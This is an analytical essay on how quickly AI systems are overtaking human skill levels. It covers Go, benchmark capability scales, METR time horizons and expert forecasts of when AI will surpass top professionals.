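Players may have become stronger by studying AI. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played from 1950 to 2021. They scored each move as

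100 − (W_AI − W_human),

where W_AI is the percentage chance of winning after the program's favourite move and W_human the chance after the player's. Both the quality and the novelty of the players' moves rose after programs became superhuman. Scientific American adds that new moves had on average been worse than familiar ones before AlphaGo's wins, and were better afterwards.

In *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, a competitive Go player who writes as tuesdaybornwhale thinks that professionals have mostly memorised the programs' openings. The study by Shin and colleagues covered only the first 60 moves of games that usually last about 240, and earlier work by a related group had found no improvement after move 60. Shin and colleagues tested the memorisation explanation and concluded that it couldn't account for all of the gain, since play also improved after a move new to their database.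 Tuesdaybornwhale replies that players memorise patterns for one corner at a time, so a whole board can be new by move 7 while both players are still using memorised moves.

*How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar improvement in 749,190 moves from 2015 to 2019. Before a superhuman program became publicly available, professionals' moves lowered their chance of winning by an average of 2.47 percentage points compared with the program's best move. Afterwards the gap shrank by 30.5 per cent, with larger gains for younger players. The improvement was greatest early in the game, as the critic would expect. Players also made fewer serious errors. This suggests that they learned more than openings, though an early slip can change the estimated chance of winning more than a late one.

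Lee Sedol gives AI more credit. In September 2026, he said the gap between him and Shin Jin-seo was like "heaven and earth" and that he would now need a handicap to play Shin (장, 2026, *알파고 이후 AI 고도화… 쓸수록 새로운 '인간의 수' 나온다*). He attributed the gap to advances in AI, although he had also been retired since 2019.

Go is a poor guide to what happens to a profession once AI is better at the work. Professional players aren't allowed to use AI during a match, and the audience wants to watch people play. Shin Jin-seo earned 250 million won, roughly $180,000, from a series against AI in which he needed a head start. A client who needs a contract or a diagnosis has less reason to care whether a person produced it.

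## How fast are AI systems moving up the range of human skill?

Averages over many benchmarks show AI systems improving fairly steadily, at a rate that roughly doubled in 2024 and may have risen again since late 2025. In one projection, they match top performers on technical tests in October 2027. That date is much less certain than it looks, because hardly anyone has measured how top performers do on the same tests.

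### One scale for many benchmarks

A single benchmark can track progress only for a short time. Weak models all score close to zero and strong ones close to 100 per cent, so it can't rank models within either group. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem by combining 38 benchmarks of different difficulty. Epoch AI uses the same method for its Epoch Capabilities Index.

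The method gives each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. A model's expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

When C equals D, the model scores 50 per cent. With a slope of 2, it scores 73 per cent when C is half a unit above D, 88 per cent at one unit and 98 per cent at two. The curve is S-shaped and nearly flat at both ends, where even a large difference in capability hardly changes the score.

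The method can compare models that have never been tested on the same benchmark. Suppose benchmarks A and B both have a slope of 2, and one model scores 88 per cent on A and 27 per cent on B. A's difficulty is one unit below that model's capability and B's is half a unit above it, so B is 1.5 units harder than A. If a second model scores 50 per cent on A and a third scores 50 per cent on B, the third is 1.5 units more capable than the second.

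Ho's team used software to find the values that best fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models. The zero point and unit size are arbitrary. The team set zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an easy test of common sense. On this scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The best models gained an average of 0.55 units a year (95 per cent interval 0.45 to 0.67), about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Epoch's index adjusts the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150.

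### Adding people to the scale

In March 2026, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab placed groups of people on this scale by treating each group as another model. It first removed eight benchmarks that are easy for people but hard for AI. With those included, the average person ranked above domain experts, because crowd workers had mostly taken easy tests and experts had mostly taken hard ones.

| Group | Capability | When the best models reach it |
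|---|---|---|
| Average person | 0.55 | December 2022 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | February 2024 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | May 2025 |
| Committee of experts | 2.97 | Not given |
| Top performer | 4.53 | October 2027 (projected) |

On this scale, top performers are 1.99 units above domain experts, who are 1.99 units above the average person. The crossing dates are evenly spaced because these gaps are equal and the lab read every date from a straight line fitted to the three best models at each point in time. The even spacing therefore isn't evidence of steady progress.

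### How much October 2027 depends on two scores

The line rises 1.99 units in the 29 months from May 2025 to October 2027, so its slope is

1.99 / (29/12) = 0.82 units a year.

The lab gives a 95 per cent interval from May 2027 to March 2028, or five months on either side of its central estimate. It notes that the interval leaves out uncertainty about the top performers' level. An error of 0.5 units in that level would move the date by 0.5/0.82 years, or about seven months. A true level of 4.03 would put the crossing in March 2027 and one of 5.03 would put it in May 2028, both outside the interval.

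An error of that size could easily occur, because the lab lists only two scores for top performers. A top player got 90 per cent on GeoBench, a test based on a geography game, and the gold medallist got 90 per cent on the hardest MATH problems. By the formula, a score of 90 per cent puts someone 2.2/α units above a benchmark's difficulty, where α is the slope, and a score of 95 per cent puts them 2.9/α units above it. If the slope is 1.5, the difference is 0.5 units. If one benchmark alone set the level, a few more right answers on it from one person could therefore move the date by seven months.

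A single scale of overall capability also fits GeoBench scores poorly. Ho and colleagues found that Gemini models do better on GeoBench than that scale predicts and several Claude models do worse. Neither test resembles writing a legal memo or conducting an audit, so the projection is weak evidence of when AI will surpass the best lawyers or auditors.

The projected date also depends on the rate of progress. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 2.81 on the lab's version of the scale. At the 0.55 units a year that Ho's team measured, the remaining 1.72 units would take just over three years, which puts the crossing in autumn 2028. This estimate is rough because the lab's version of the scale uses different benchmarks from the team's.

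The domain experts' level isn't much more certain. It is based on two groups of scientists who took GPQA Diamond and on an MMLU score estimated by the test's creators.

### Four skills instead of one

In late summer 2026 the lab replaced the single scale with four, so that a model could be strong at science questions and weak at puzzles. In the new version, the expected score on a benchmark is

g + (1 − g) / (1 + e^(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d))),

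where g is the score from pure guessing, θ₁ to θ₄ are the four skills, a₁ to a₄ measure how much the benchmark depends on each, and d is its difficulty. Because the formula adds the skills together, strength in one can make up for weakness in another. The software worked out the four skills from patterns in the scores, and the lab then named them.

| Skill | Typical benchmarks | Best models in August 2026 | Projection |
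|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract reasoning | Visual puzzles such as ARC-AGI-2 | About level with skilled generalists | Domain experts by spring 2027, top performers by mid-2028 |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath | Above every human group | Already passed |
| Agentic work | Remote Labor Index, programming tasks | About level with skilled generalists | Committee of experts by mid-2027 |
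| Older question answering | Tests of everyday knowledge | Current models not tested | None |

The scientific result is less impressive than it sounds. On a test of chemistry knowledge, people with PhDs in the field scored 43 per cent and the best model scored 81 per cent. But every model since 2023 has outscored the human groups on this skill, including models nobody would have trusted with research. The lab attributes this to the benchmarks, which test memory for facts from a whole field more than the ability to do science.

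The projections for the other two skills depend heavily on assumptions. Only 6 per cent of the possible pairings of test-taker and benchmark have a score, and the average test-taker has about six scores. With so few scores, many different sets of skills fit the data equally well. To get a stable answer, the lab had to assume that a committee of experts is at least as good as one expert at everything, that an expert is at least as good as a generalist, and that each new model in a family probably improves on the last.

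Even then, only six of the lab's ten runs of the calculation agreed, and the dates in the table come from those six. In the other four, the human groups are much weaker at agentic work, so AI would soon pass all of them, but the best models are below even the average person in abstract reasoning. Both sets of results fit the existing scores equally well. In the six runs that agreed, some of the 95 per cent intervals for the dates extend to about 2035.

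The evidence for the human levels in agentic work is especially weak. The committee-of-experts level is based on three scores, one from FrontierMath and two from sets of professional questions in finance and law. The finance and law scores are the rates at which experts agreed with each other. None of the three comes from the kind of long task that defines agentic work. The lab also moved the MATH gold medallist's score from the top-performer level to the domain-expert level, which left the top-performer level with only GeoBench and the best human score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning puzzles.

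### Progress against questions of known difficulty

Adding new models or benchmarks to Epoch's index can change every model's score. A framework called ADeLe avoids this by rating the questions themselves. A language model rated 16,108 questions from 0 to 5 or more on 18 kinds of demand, such as spatial reasoning or scientific knowledge, and people checked a sample of the ratings. A model's ability on one kind of demand is roughly the level at which it answers half the questions correctly, counting only questions whose other demands are no higher than that level.

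The lab plotted these abilities for 21 models. In every area where the lab could make the comparison, AI passed the level of a good pupil of 13 or 14 in 2023 or 2024. AI reached the level of most graduate knowledge questions in 2024 or 2025. Progress was nearly linear on almost every dimension, with no plateaus or jumps.

These results support a steady trend up to 2025 but can't show whether AI has passed the best people. The set has no questions above level 5, so it tests the strongest models mostly on questions too easy for them. It also leaves out Claude models and work that requires tools.

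### METR's time horizons

METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete, a method it introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). A task's length is the time a skilled person takes to do it, and a model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which it has a 50 per cent chance of success. Agents usually finish a task several times faster than people do, so the time horizon isn't how long a model can work.

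METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. METR pays professionals to attempt more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. Each model then tries every task six times. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results, which can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β),

where p is the chance of success, t the human time for the task, h the 50 per cent horizon, and β how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80 per cent horizon is the value of t at which p is 0.8, which works out as h / 4^(1/β). If β is 0.6, a model with a 50 per cent horizon of ten hours has an 80 per cent horizon of only one hour.

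GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A 50 per cent horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model has an even chance of success on each task.

Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists horizons for several leading models. The last column here is calculated from them:

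| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Doubling time since the model above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | – |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6.3 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 3.7 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3.0 months |

METR originally estimated that AI time horizons doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Using a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. *METR Time Horizons* (2026) reports that growth sped up from about threefold a year to tenfold. It forecasts that the pace will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of computing budgets and can no longer grow so quickly. The 80 per cent horizons are much shorter but have grown at a similar rate.

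Time horizons don't show where AI falls in the range of human skill. The professionals who were timed on the tasks had about five years' experience on average and were new to the project, like a freelancer or a recent hire. A top performer might finish a 12-hour task in much less time and do it better. METR also expects horizons to vary enormously between kinds of work, and has found that agents do much worse when people judge their work as a whole than when automatic tests score it.

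### Why the latest horizons are unreliable

To measure a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks the model can do and some it can't. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so the upper end of its horizon is almost unknown. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95 per cent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, which covers more than 14 months of progress at one doubling every four months. Cotra, who works at METR, adds that the set has few very long tasks and that METR often had to guess how long those would take a person.

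Even so, she concluded in March that her January forecast of a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of 2026 had been too cautious. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable. The forecast may well have come true, but the old tasks can't reliably measure a horizon that long.

The horizons may also have been misleading at the lower end. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of the time humans take. For AI, 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult than two-minute tasks. Increasing the horizon tenfold from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it tenfold from 30 minutes to five hours. Most of the rise between GPT-4 and o1 was in the easier range, so progress since o1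 may have sped up even more than the doubling times suggest.

METR has since made its tests harder. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

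### Horizons on real research tasks

The companies' own records give much shorter horizons. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the 80 per cent horizon for real research work at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for vague or impossible requests. Estimates based on benchmarks are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Part of the difference is because METR's professionals lacked the background knowledge that a company's own researchers have, so the same task would count as longer on METR's scale.

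Naam also argues that the real horizons are growing much more slowly. OpenAI reports that between March and October 2026 its agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's curve to these four numbers, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical lengths, gives a rough idea of the horizons:

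| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 18 months |

The 80 per cent figures are weaker because they extend the curve to tasks much shorter than those in the data. If they are roughly accurate, both sides of the dispute are partly right, because agents are quickly getting better at long tasks they used to fail but only slowly becoming more reliable at short ones. An employer who needs dependable work would notice much less progress than METR's 50 per cent horizons suggest.

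OpenAI's figures could also understate progress, because researchers may give harder work to better agents. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a report from the Russian site iXBT, notes that the company warns about such changes in the work. Success also depends on the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent at writing code for the systems that run its finished models.

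### Has progress sped up?

Ho's team found that the best models' gains on their capability scores sped up in April 2024, from 0.352 units a year to 0.689, or 1.95 times as much. Their method isn't very reliable, because it also detected a change of pace in 38 per cent of simulated histories that had none. But METR's horizons independently show a faster pace from 2024. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, probably explain much of the increase, although the first came out several months after April.

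The evidence for another acceleration since then comes mostly from one company. METR estimates that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. This estimate uses Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index and includes unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with no other change of pace, could explain the results from the public models alone. The unreleased models make that explanation hard to defend.

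80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR's wider range for the speed-up is 1.3 to 3 times, and that the estimate covers only easily measured tasks. METR attributes about 80 per cent of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its research. Naam replies that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the gain.

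Other companies' models show a smaller change. According to iXBT, OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, 17 per cent faster than Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year for the whole field since late 2024.

Whether progress looks steady also depends on the units. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI capability has equal steps as degrees Celsius do, so nobody can say that one improvement was twice as large as another. Ho's team found that time horizons rise roughly in proportion to e^(3.69C), where C is the capability score. A steady gain of 0.55 units a year is therefore equivalent to a horizon that grows more than sevenfold every year. The same problem affects TasteVal's two measures of research skill, one of which doubles about five times as fast as the other. Changing the units doesn't change how models and people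 rank, so tests can show that AI has passed top performers, but a forecast of when it will do so has to assume that scores in the chosen units will keep rising at the same rate.

### How long AI took to cross the human range before

In the lab's projection, AI goes from the level of the average person to that of top performers on technical tests in just under five years. Progress in board games was much slower. AI Impacts, a project that studies the history of AI, estimates that chess programs took about 50 years to get from a beginner's level to beating the best players, and Go programs took at least 30. Image recognition took about three years to get from an untrained person's accuracy to a trained person's on a standard set of photographs.

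AI moved through the top of the human range faster in Go. AlphaGo's wins over Fan Hui and Ke Jie were 19 months apart, while the lab projects a gap of 29 months between matching domain experts and matching top performers in knowledge work. The combined scores for knowledge work have risen steadily, and the rise sped up in 2024. They show no plateau like the years Go programs spent at amateur level, and so far no jump like AlphaGo's.

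A steady rise in general capability can produce sudden changes in particular kinds of work. Under the formula for benchmark scores, a model's score goes from 10 to 90 per cent as its capability rises by 4.4/α units, where α is the benchmark's slope. At 0.82 units a year, that takes 16 months if the slope is 4 and about six months if it is 10. The best score on First Proof's mathematics problems rose from two out of ten to nine out of ten in eight months, which is compatible with steady progress in general capability. In a profession made up of many such tasks, AI could overtake people quite suddenly at each one, but at different times.

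## When do forecasters expect the best practitioners to be passed?

Forecasters disagree by decades about when AI will surpass the best practitioners. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They work at the AI Futures Project, a small group that publishes scenarios and forecasts about AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the typical expert expected a similar milestone in about 2050. Different definitions explain some of the gap, but the two groups also have very different expectations for the next few years.

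### The predictions

The earliest dates come mostly from people who build AI or invest in it. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in January 2026 that AI was six to twelve months from handling most software engineering from start to finish. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* describes a broader prediction by his company as unlikely to come true. Nathan Benaich, an investor, ended the predictions in his yearly *State of AI Report* with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that Benaich didn't define AGI, so nobody can score the prediction fairly.

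The table's entries for Elon Musk, Mustafa Suleyman, Demis Hassabis, Andrej Karpathy and Metaculus come from TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026). This is a weak source, since it gives 2040 as the result of a survey that found 2047. Portfolio.hu's press report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes AI Impacts' latest survey of AI researchers, and Playtech.ro's press report *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes another by the news site Cybernews.

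| Who | When stated | Milestone | Date and probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, xAI | January 2026 | AGI | End of 2026 |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | January 2026 | AI does most software engineering from start to finish | July 2026 to January 2027 |
| Anthropic | 2025 | AI intellectually ahead of Nobel prizewinners in most relevant fields | Early 2027 |
| Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft AI | February 2026 | Human-level performance on most professional tasks | February to August 2027 |
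| Nathan Benaich, investor | October 2026 | AGI, undefined | 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028, without a deliberate slowdown |
| 103 researchers (Cybernews) | October 2026 | AI equal to a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks | 22% of them say it exists; another 24% say within two years |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Early 2026 | AGI | About 50% by 2030 |
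| Metaculus users | Early 2026 | AGI | 25% by 2029, 50% by 2033 |
| Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI | By early 2026 | AGI | About a decade away |
| 1,580 researchers (AI Impacts) | December 2024, published September 2026 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2042 |
| Superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute) | April–May 2026 | AI beats the 90th percentile in every non-physical occupation | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |
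| Experts (Forecasting Research Institute) | April–May 2026 | The same | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |

### How much of the disagreement comes from definitions

Suleyman's milestone could arrive many years before the Forecasting Research Institute's, even if everyone agreed about the pace of progress, because it is easier to meet. He predicted human-level work on most professional tasks, and on GDPval's self-contained tasks experts already prefer the AI's version or call it a tie about three-quarters of the time. The institute asked about a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much as the person.

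The word "every" makes this standard much harder to meet. If AI had an independent 95 per cent chance of qualifying in each of GDPval's 44 occupations, its chance of qualifying in all of them would be 0.95^44, or about 10 per cent. In practice one model would probably do well or badly in many occupations at once, but a single occupation in which AI lagged could still delay the date for years. Although the standard is hard to meet, it only requires the 90th percentile, which is well below the best practitioners. A footnote in the institute's post mentions a stricter standard, top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical tasks.

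The 2050 date assumes that the milestone arrives before 2100, which the experts gave an 80 per cent chance. If it does, they put the chance at 25 per cent by 2039, 50 per cent by 2050 and 75 per cent by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 gives overall chances of roughly 20 per cent by 2039, which is 13 years away, 40 per cent by 2050 and 60 per cent by 2065. The experts' overall even-odds date is therefore in the late 2050s rather than 2050.

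AI Impacts has found that wording has an even larger effect. It asks some researchers when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when every occupation will be fully automatable. The table gives the years by which they expected a 50% chance of each. The dates in the last column for 2022 and 2023 come from *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026).

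| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | – |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. A gap of 56 years means at least one set of answers is unreliable. The researchers may have thought of "tasks" as short and technical and "occupations" as including trust, responsibility and physical work, but AI Impacts isn't sure of the reason. Only about 10 per cent of the people it invited replied. AI Impacts also thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in the journals and conferences it sampled from.

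The Forecasting Research Institute once misread one of its own questions. It had asked its panel about slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030, and reported that experts gave the rapid scenario a 23 per cent chance. But the question was what share of the panel would later choose each scenario as the closest to reality, not how likely each scenario was. A comment on the institute's *Introducing LEAP* thanks it for correcting the report.

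Better definitions wouldn't end the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues write that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. They had language models draft most of their report, but the institute's panel supports the point. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts, even though everyone answered identical questions. The other half came from each expert's own uncertainty.

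### Will AI speed up AI research?

People who expect AI to pass top experts within two or three years usually assume that AI will do much of the research needed to get there. The AI Futures Project starts with a milestone called the Automated Coder, at which the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In its simplest method, u is how many times as fast AI makes those engineers today, and the gain, u − 1, doubles every T months. The milestone then arrives in

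T × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

months, where U is the speed-up that corresponds to an Automated Coder. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the project, puts U at 20. The dates here follow from that value and three estimates of u that he considered:

| Source of the estimate | Current speed-up, u | Doubling time, T | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom of the range in a METR experiment | 1.04 | 5 months | Spring 2030 |
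| Kokotajlo's own estimate, August 2026 | 2 | 5 months | Spring 2028 |
| Anthropic's staff, April 2026 | 4 | 3.5 months | Early 2027 |

METR thinks its experiment underestimated the gain from AI, because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff may have overestimated their own gains. It is therefore unclear how much AI helps programmers today, and that uncertainty alone shifts the forecast date of the milestone by about three years.

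The November forecast was so much earlier because of METR's estimate for Anthropic. If progress was 1.9 times as fast as before and AI caused 80 per cent of the acceleration, AI would account for a speed-up of 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7. In August, even the most aggressive version of AI Futures' model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up that large by November. Lifland and colleagues then kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate. In those, the median date for a "superhuman AI researcher" is February 2027. A company would rather rely on such an AI alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to the middle of 2028.

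Keeping only the matching futures treats METR's estimate as close to certain. Suppose METR would report a speed-up this large 80 per cent of the time if it were real, and 10 per cent of the time if it weren't. Starting from a chance of 4 per cent, the report would raise the probability that the speed-up is real to

(0.04 × 0.8) / (0.04 × 0.8 + 0.96 × 0.1) = 25 per cent.

Someone who distrusted the August model would start and end higher, and Lifland's team now thinks that model was wrong. But most of the team's new methods rely on data about one company, Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. OpenAI's target for an automated researcher is later, in March 2028, and HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026) quotes Sam Altman as saying the company may "totally fail" to meet it.

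### Will the gains reach work that is hard to check?

An AI that surpassed the best AI researchers wouldn't automatically surpass the best lawyers, and forecasters also disagree about whether skills transfer from checkable work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that AI's 50 per cent time horizon on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check is about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks. The author had expected a factor of four. On tasks picked at random from the work of AI companies, the horizon is a third to a half as long as on METR's. A forecaster who looks only at the most checkable tasks will therefore predict too early a date for AI to pass experts in other fields.

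Many researchers think current methods won't be enough to produce AGI. Voss (2026) cites a March 2025 survey of 475 researchers in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*. In that survey, 76 per cent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. In the Cybernews survey of October 2026, 52 per cent thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, 19 per cent thought current methods were enough and 26 per cent thought they might be. The questions differ, so the two surveys don't prove that opinion has shifted. The Cybernews survey also had 103 respondents, which gives it a margin of error of up to ten percentage points.

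### Will money, chips and ambition hold out?

Bengio and colleagues consider three paths plausible up to 2030. Progress could slow or stop if data or energy runs short, continue at its current rate, or accelerate if AI speeds up AI research. Developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars in data centre investment, which makes an early chip shortage less likely but doesn't guarantee that spending will keep growing. AI Futures Project members already assume some slowing. Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, but the members' median estimates put its current growth at fivefold to sevenfold a year.

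Companies may also slow down by choice. OpenAI announced pauses in some of its training in August and September 2026, and nearly 40 per cent of the researchers in the Cybernews survey want the development of the most advanced systems to slow. AI Futures' dates explicitly assume that companies go as fast as the technology allows. If the chance of AI that beats top experts before 2028 is 50 per cent without a slowdown, and there is a 30 per cent chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent it, the overall chance is 35 per cent. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel was predicting what will actually happen, so its members had to allow for pauses, laws and wars, which explains a little more of the gap between the two forecasts.

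### Where forecasters expected too little

On questions with a clear answer, forecasters have mostly expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, and AI experts somewhat less. The table adds two cases from the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) and its 2026 survey.

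| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% (superforecasters) and 8.6% (experts), in 2022 | Reached in July 2025 |
| AI solves an open problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem | About 2054 (median of AI researchers, December 2024) | Two claimed in autumn 2026, one with a computer-checked proof |
| FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, August 2025) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
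| Longest 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts, spring 2026) | 3.1 hours by 8 May |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July |

Five misses in the same direction are much stronger evidence than one, since events with a 2 per cent chance do sometimes happen. However, three of the five were about progress in mathematics. Todd, who co-founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, says that he and others often guessed halfway between the slow trend before 2024 and the faster one since, and that the faster one continued.

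The same bias probably affects the panel's longer forecasts. Its median expert expects AI to reach an 80 per cent time horizon of eight hours in 2030. Going from 3.1 hours to eight takes fewer than one and a half doublings. Even at METR's original, slower rate of one doubling every seven months, AI would reach eight hours in early 2027.

In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute recounted that the American forecaster Nate Silver had said AI would take 10 to 15 years to match the best forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one to two. Nine months later, the institute found likely parity on ForecastBench, which favours Cowen's prediction, though the doubts about that benchmark still apply. In the meantime, Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) had objected that the institute's summary made superforecasters sound more optimistic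 about AI than they were.

These successes are weaker evidence about jobs. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and they were right. Someone could therefore think the panel's date of 2050 is much too late for most measurable skills but reasonable for every non-physical occupation.

### Where predictions ran ahead of events

Musk predicted AGI by 2025 and then moved the date to 2026. Amodei's forecast for software engineering ranges from July 2026 to January 2027. In October, OpenAI's agents still failed at more than half of the research tasks that take a person two to four hours. Lee reports that Benaich scored his own ten predictions for the past year as two right, five partly right and three wrong.

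Todd found that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, as things they expected in six months tended to happen in six to 18 months. If Suleyman's upper figure of 18 months also stretched by a factor of one to three, AI would reach human level on most professional tasks between August 2027 and August 2030. This estimate could easily be wrong, because it applies a pattern from short-term predictions about AI's abilities to a longer-term and vaguer prediction.

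*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo's group published in April 2025, has the most detailed track record. In it, AI automates coding early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of the year. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65 per cent as fast as in the scenario. In August, the project used newer data to put the pace at 70 to 90 per cent.

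An average like this can obscure the figures that matter most. The newsletter Second Thoughts points out that AI had sped up research by only 17 per cent of the predicted amount, by the group's own estimate, and that benchmark scores and data centres had raised the average. A reply there notes that the leading AI companies' revenue has since overtaken the scenario's. In September 2026 Anthropic's revenue was running at about $65 billion a year, while the scenario had $38 billion for the largest company.

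The group's dates have also moved both later and earlier. On the AXRP podcast *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that the scenario's timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was late 2029. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved it to mid-2028, and AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026) reports a similar change by Lifland, from early 2032 to mid-2030. By November, the whole group expected the superhuman AI researcher, a more demanding milestone, in 2027. Changes this large within a year mean that the newest date could soon move by years again, though frequent revision is sensible when the evidence changes quickly.

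News reports often miss these revisions. In January, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* of substantial errors in articles about their longer timelines. Voss was still presenting Kokotajlo's supposed move to 2034 as news in October, after Kokotajlo had shortened his forecast twice.

### What the forecasters stand to gain

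Amodei, Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Suleyman run companies or divisions that sell AI, and they can attract investors and customers more easily if people believe it will soon do professional work. Benaich invests in AI companies. All six therefore have a financial reason to predict early dates, although the five leaders also see unreleased models before anyone else does.

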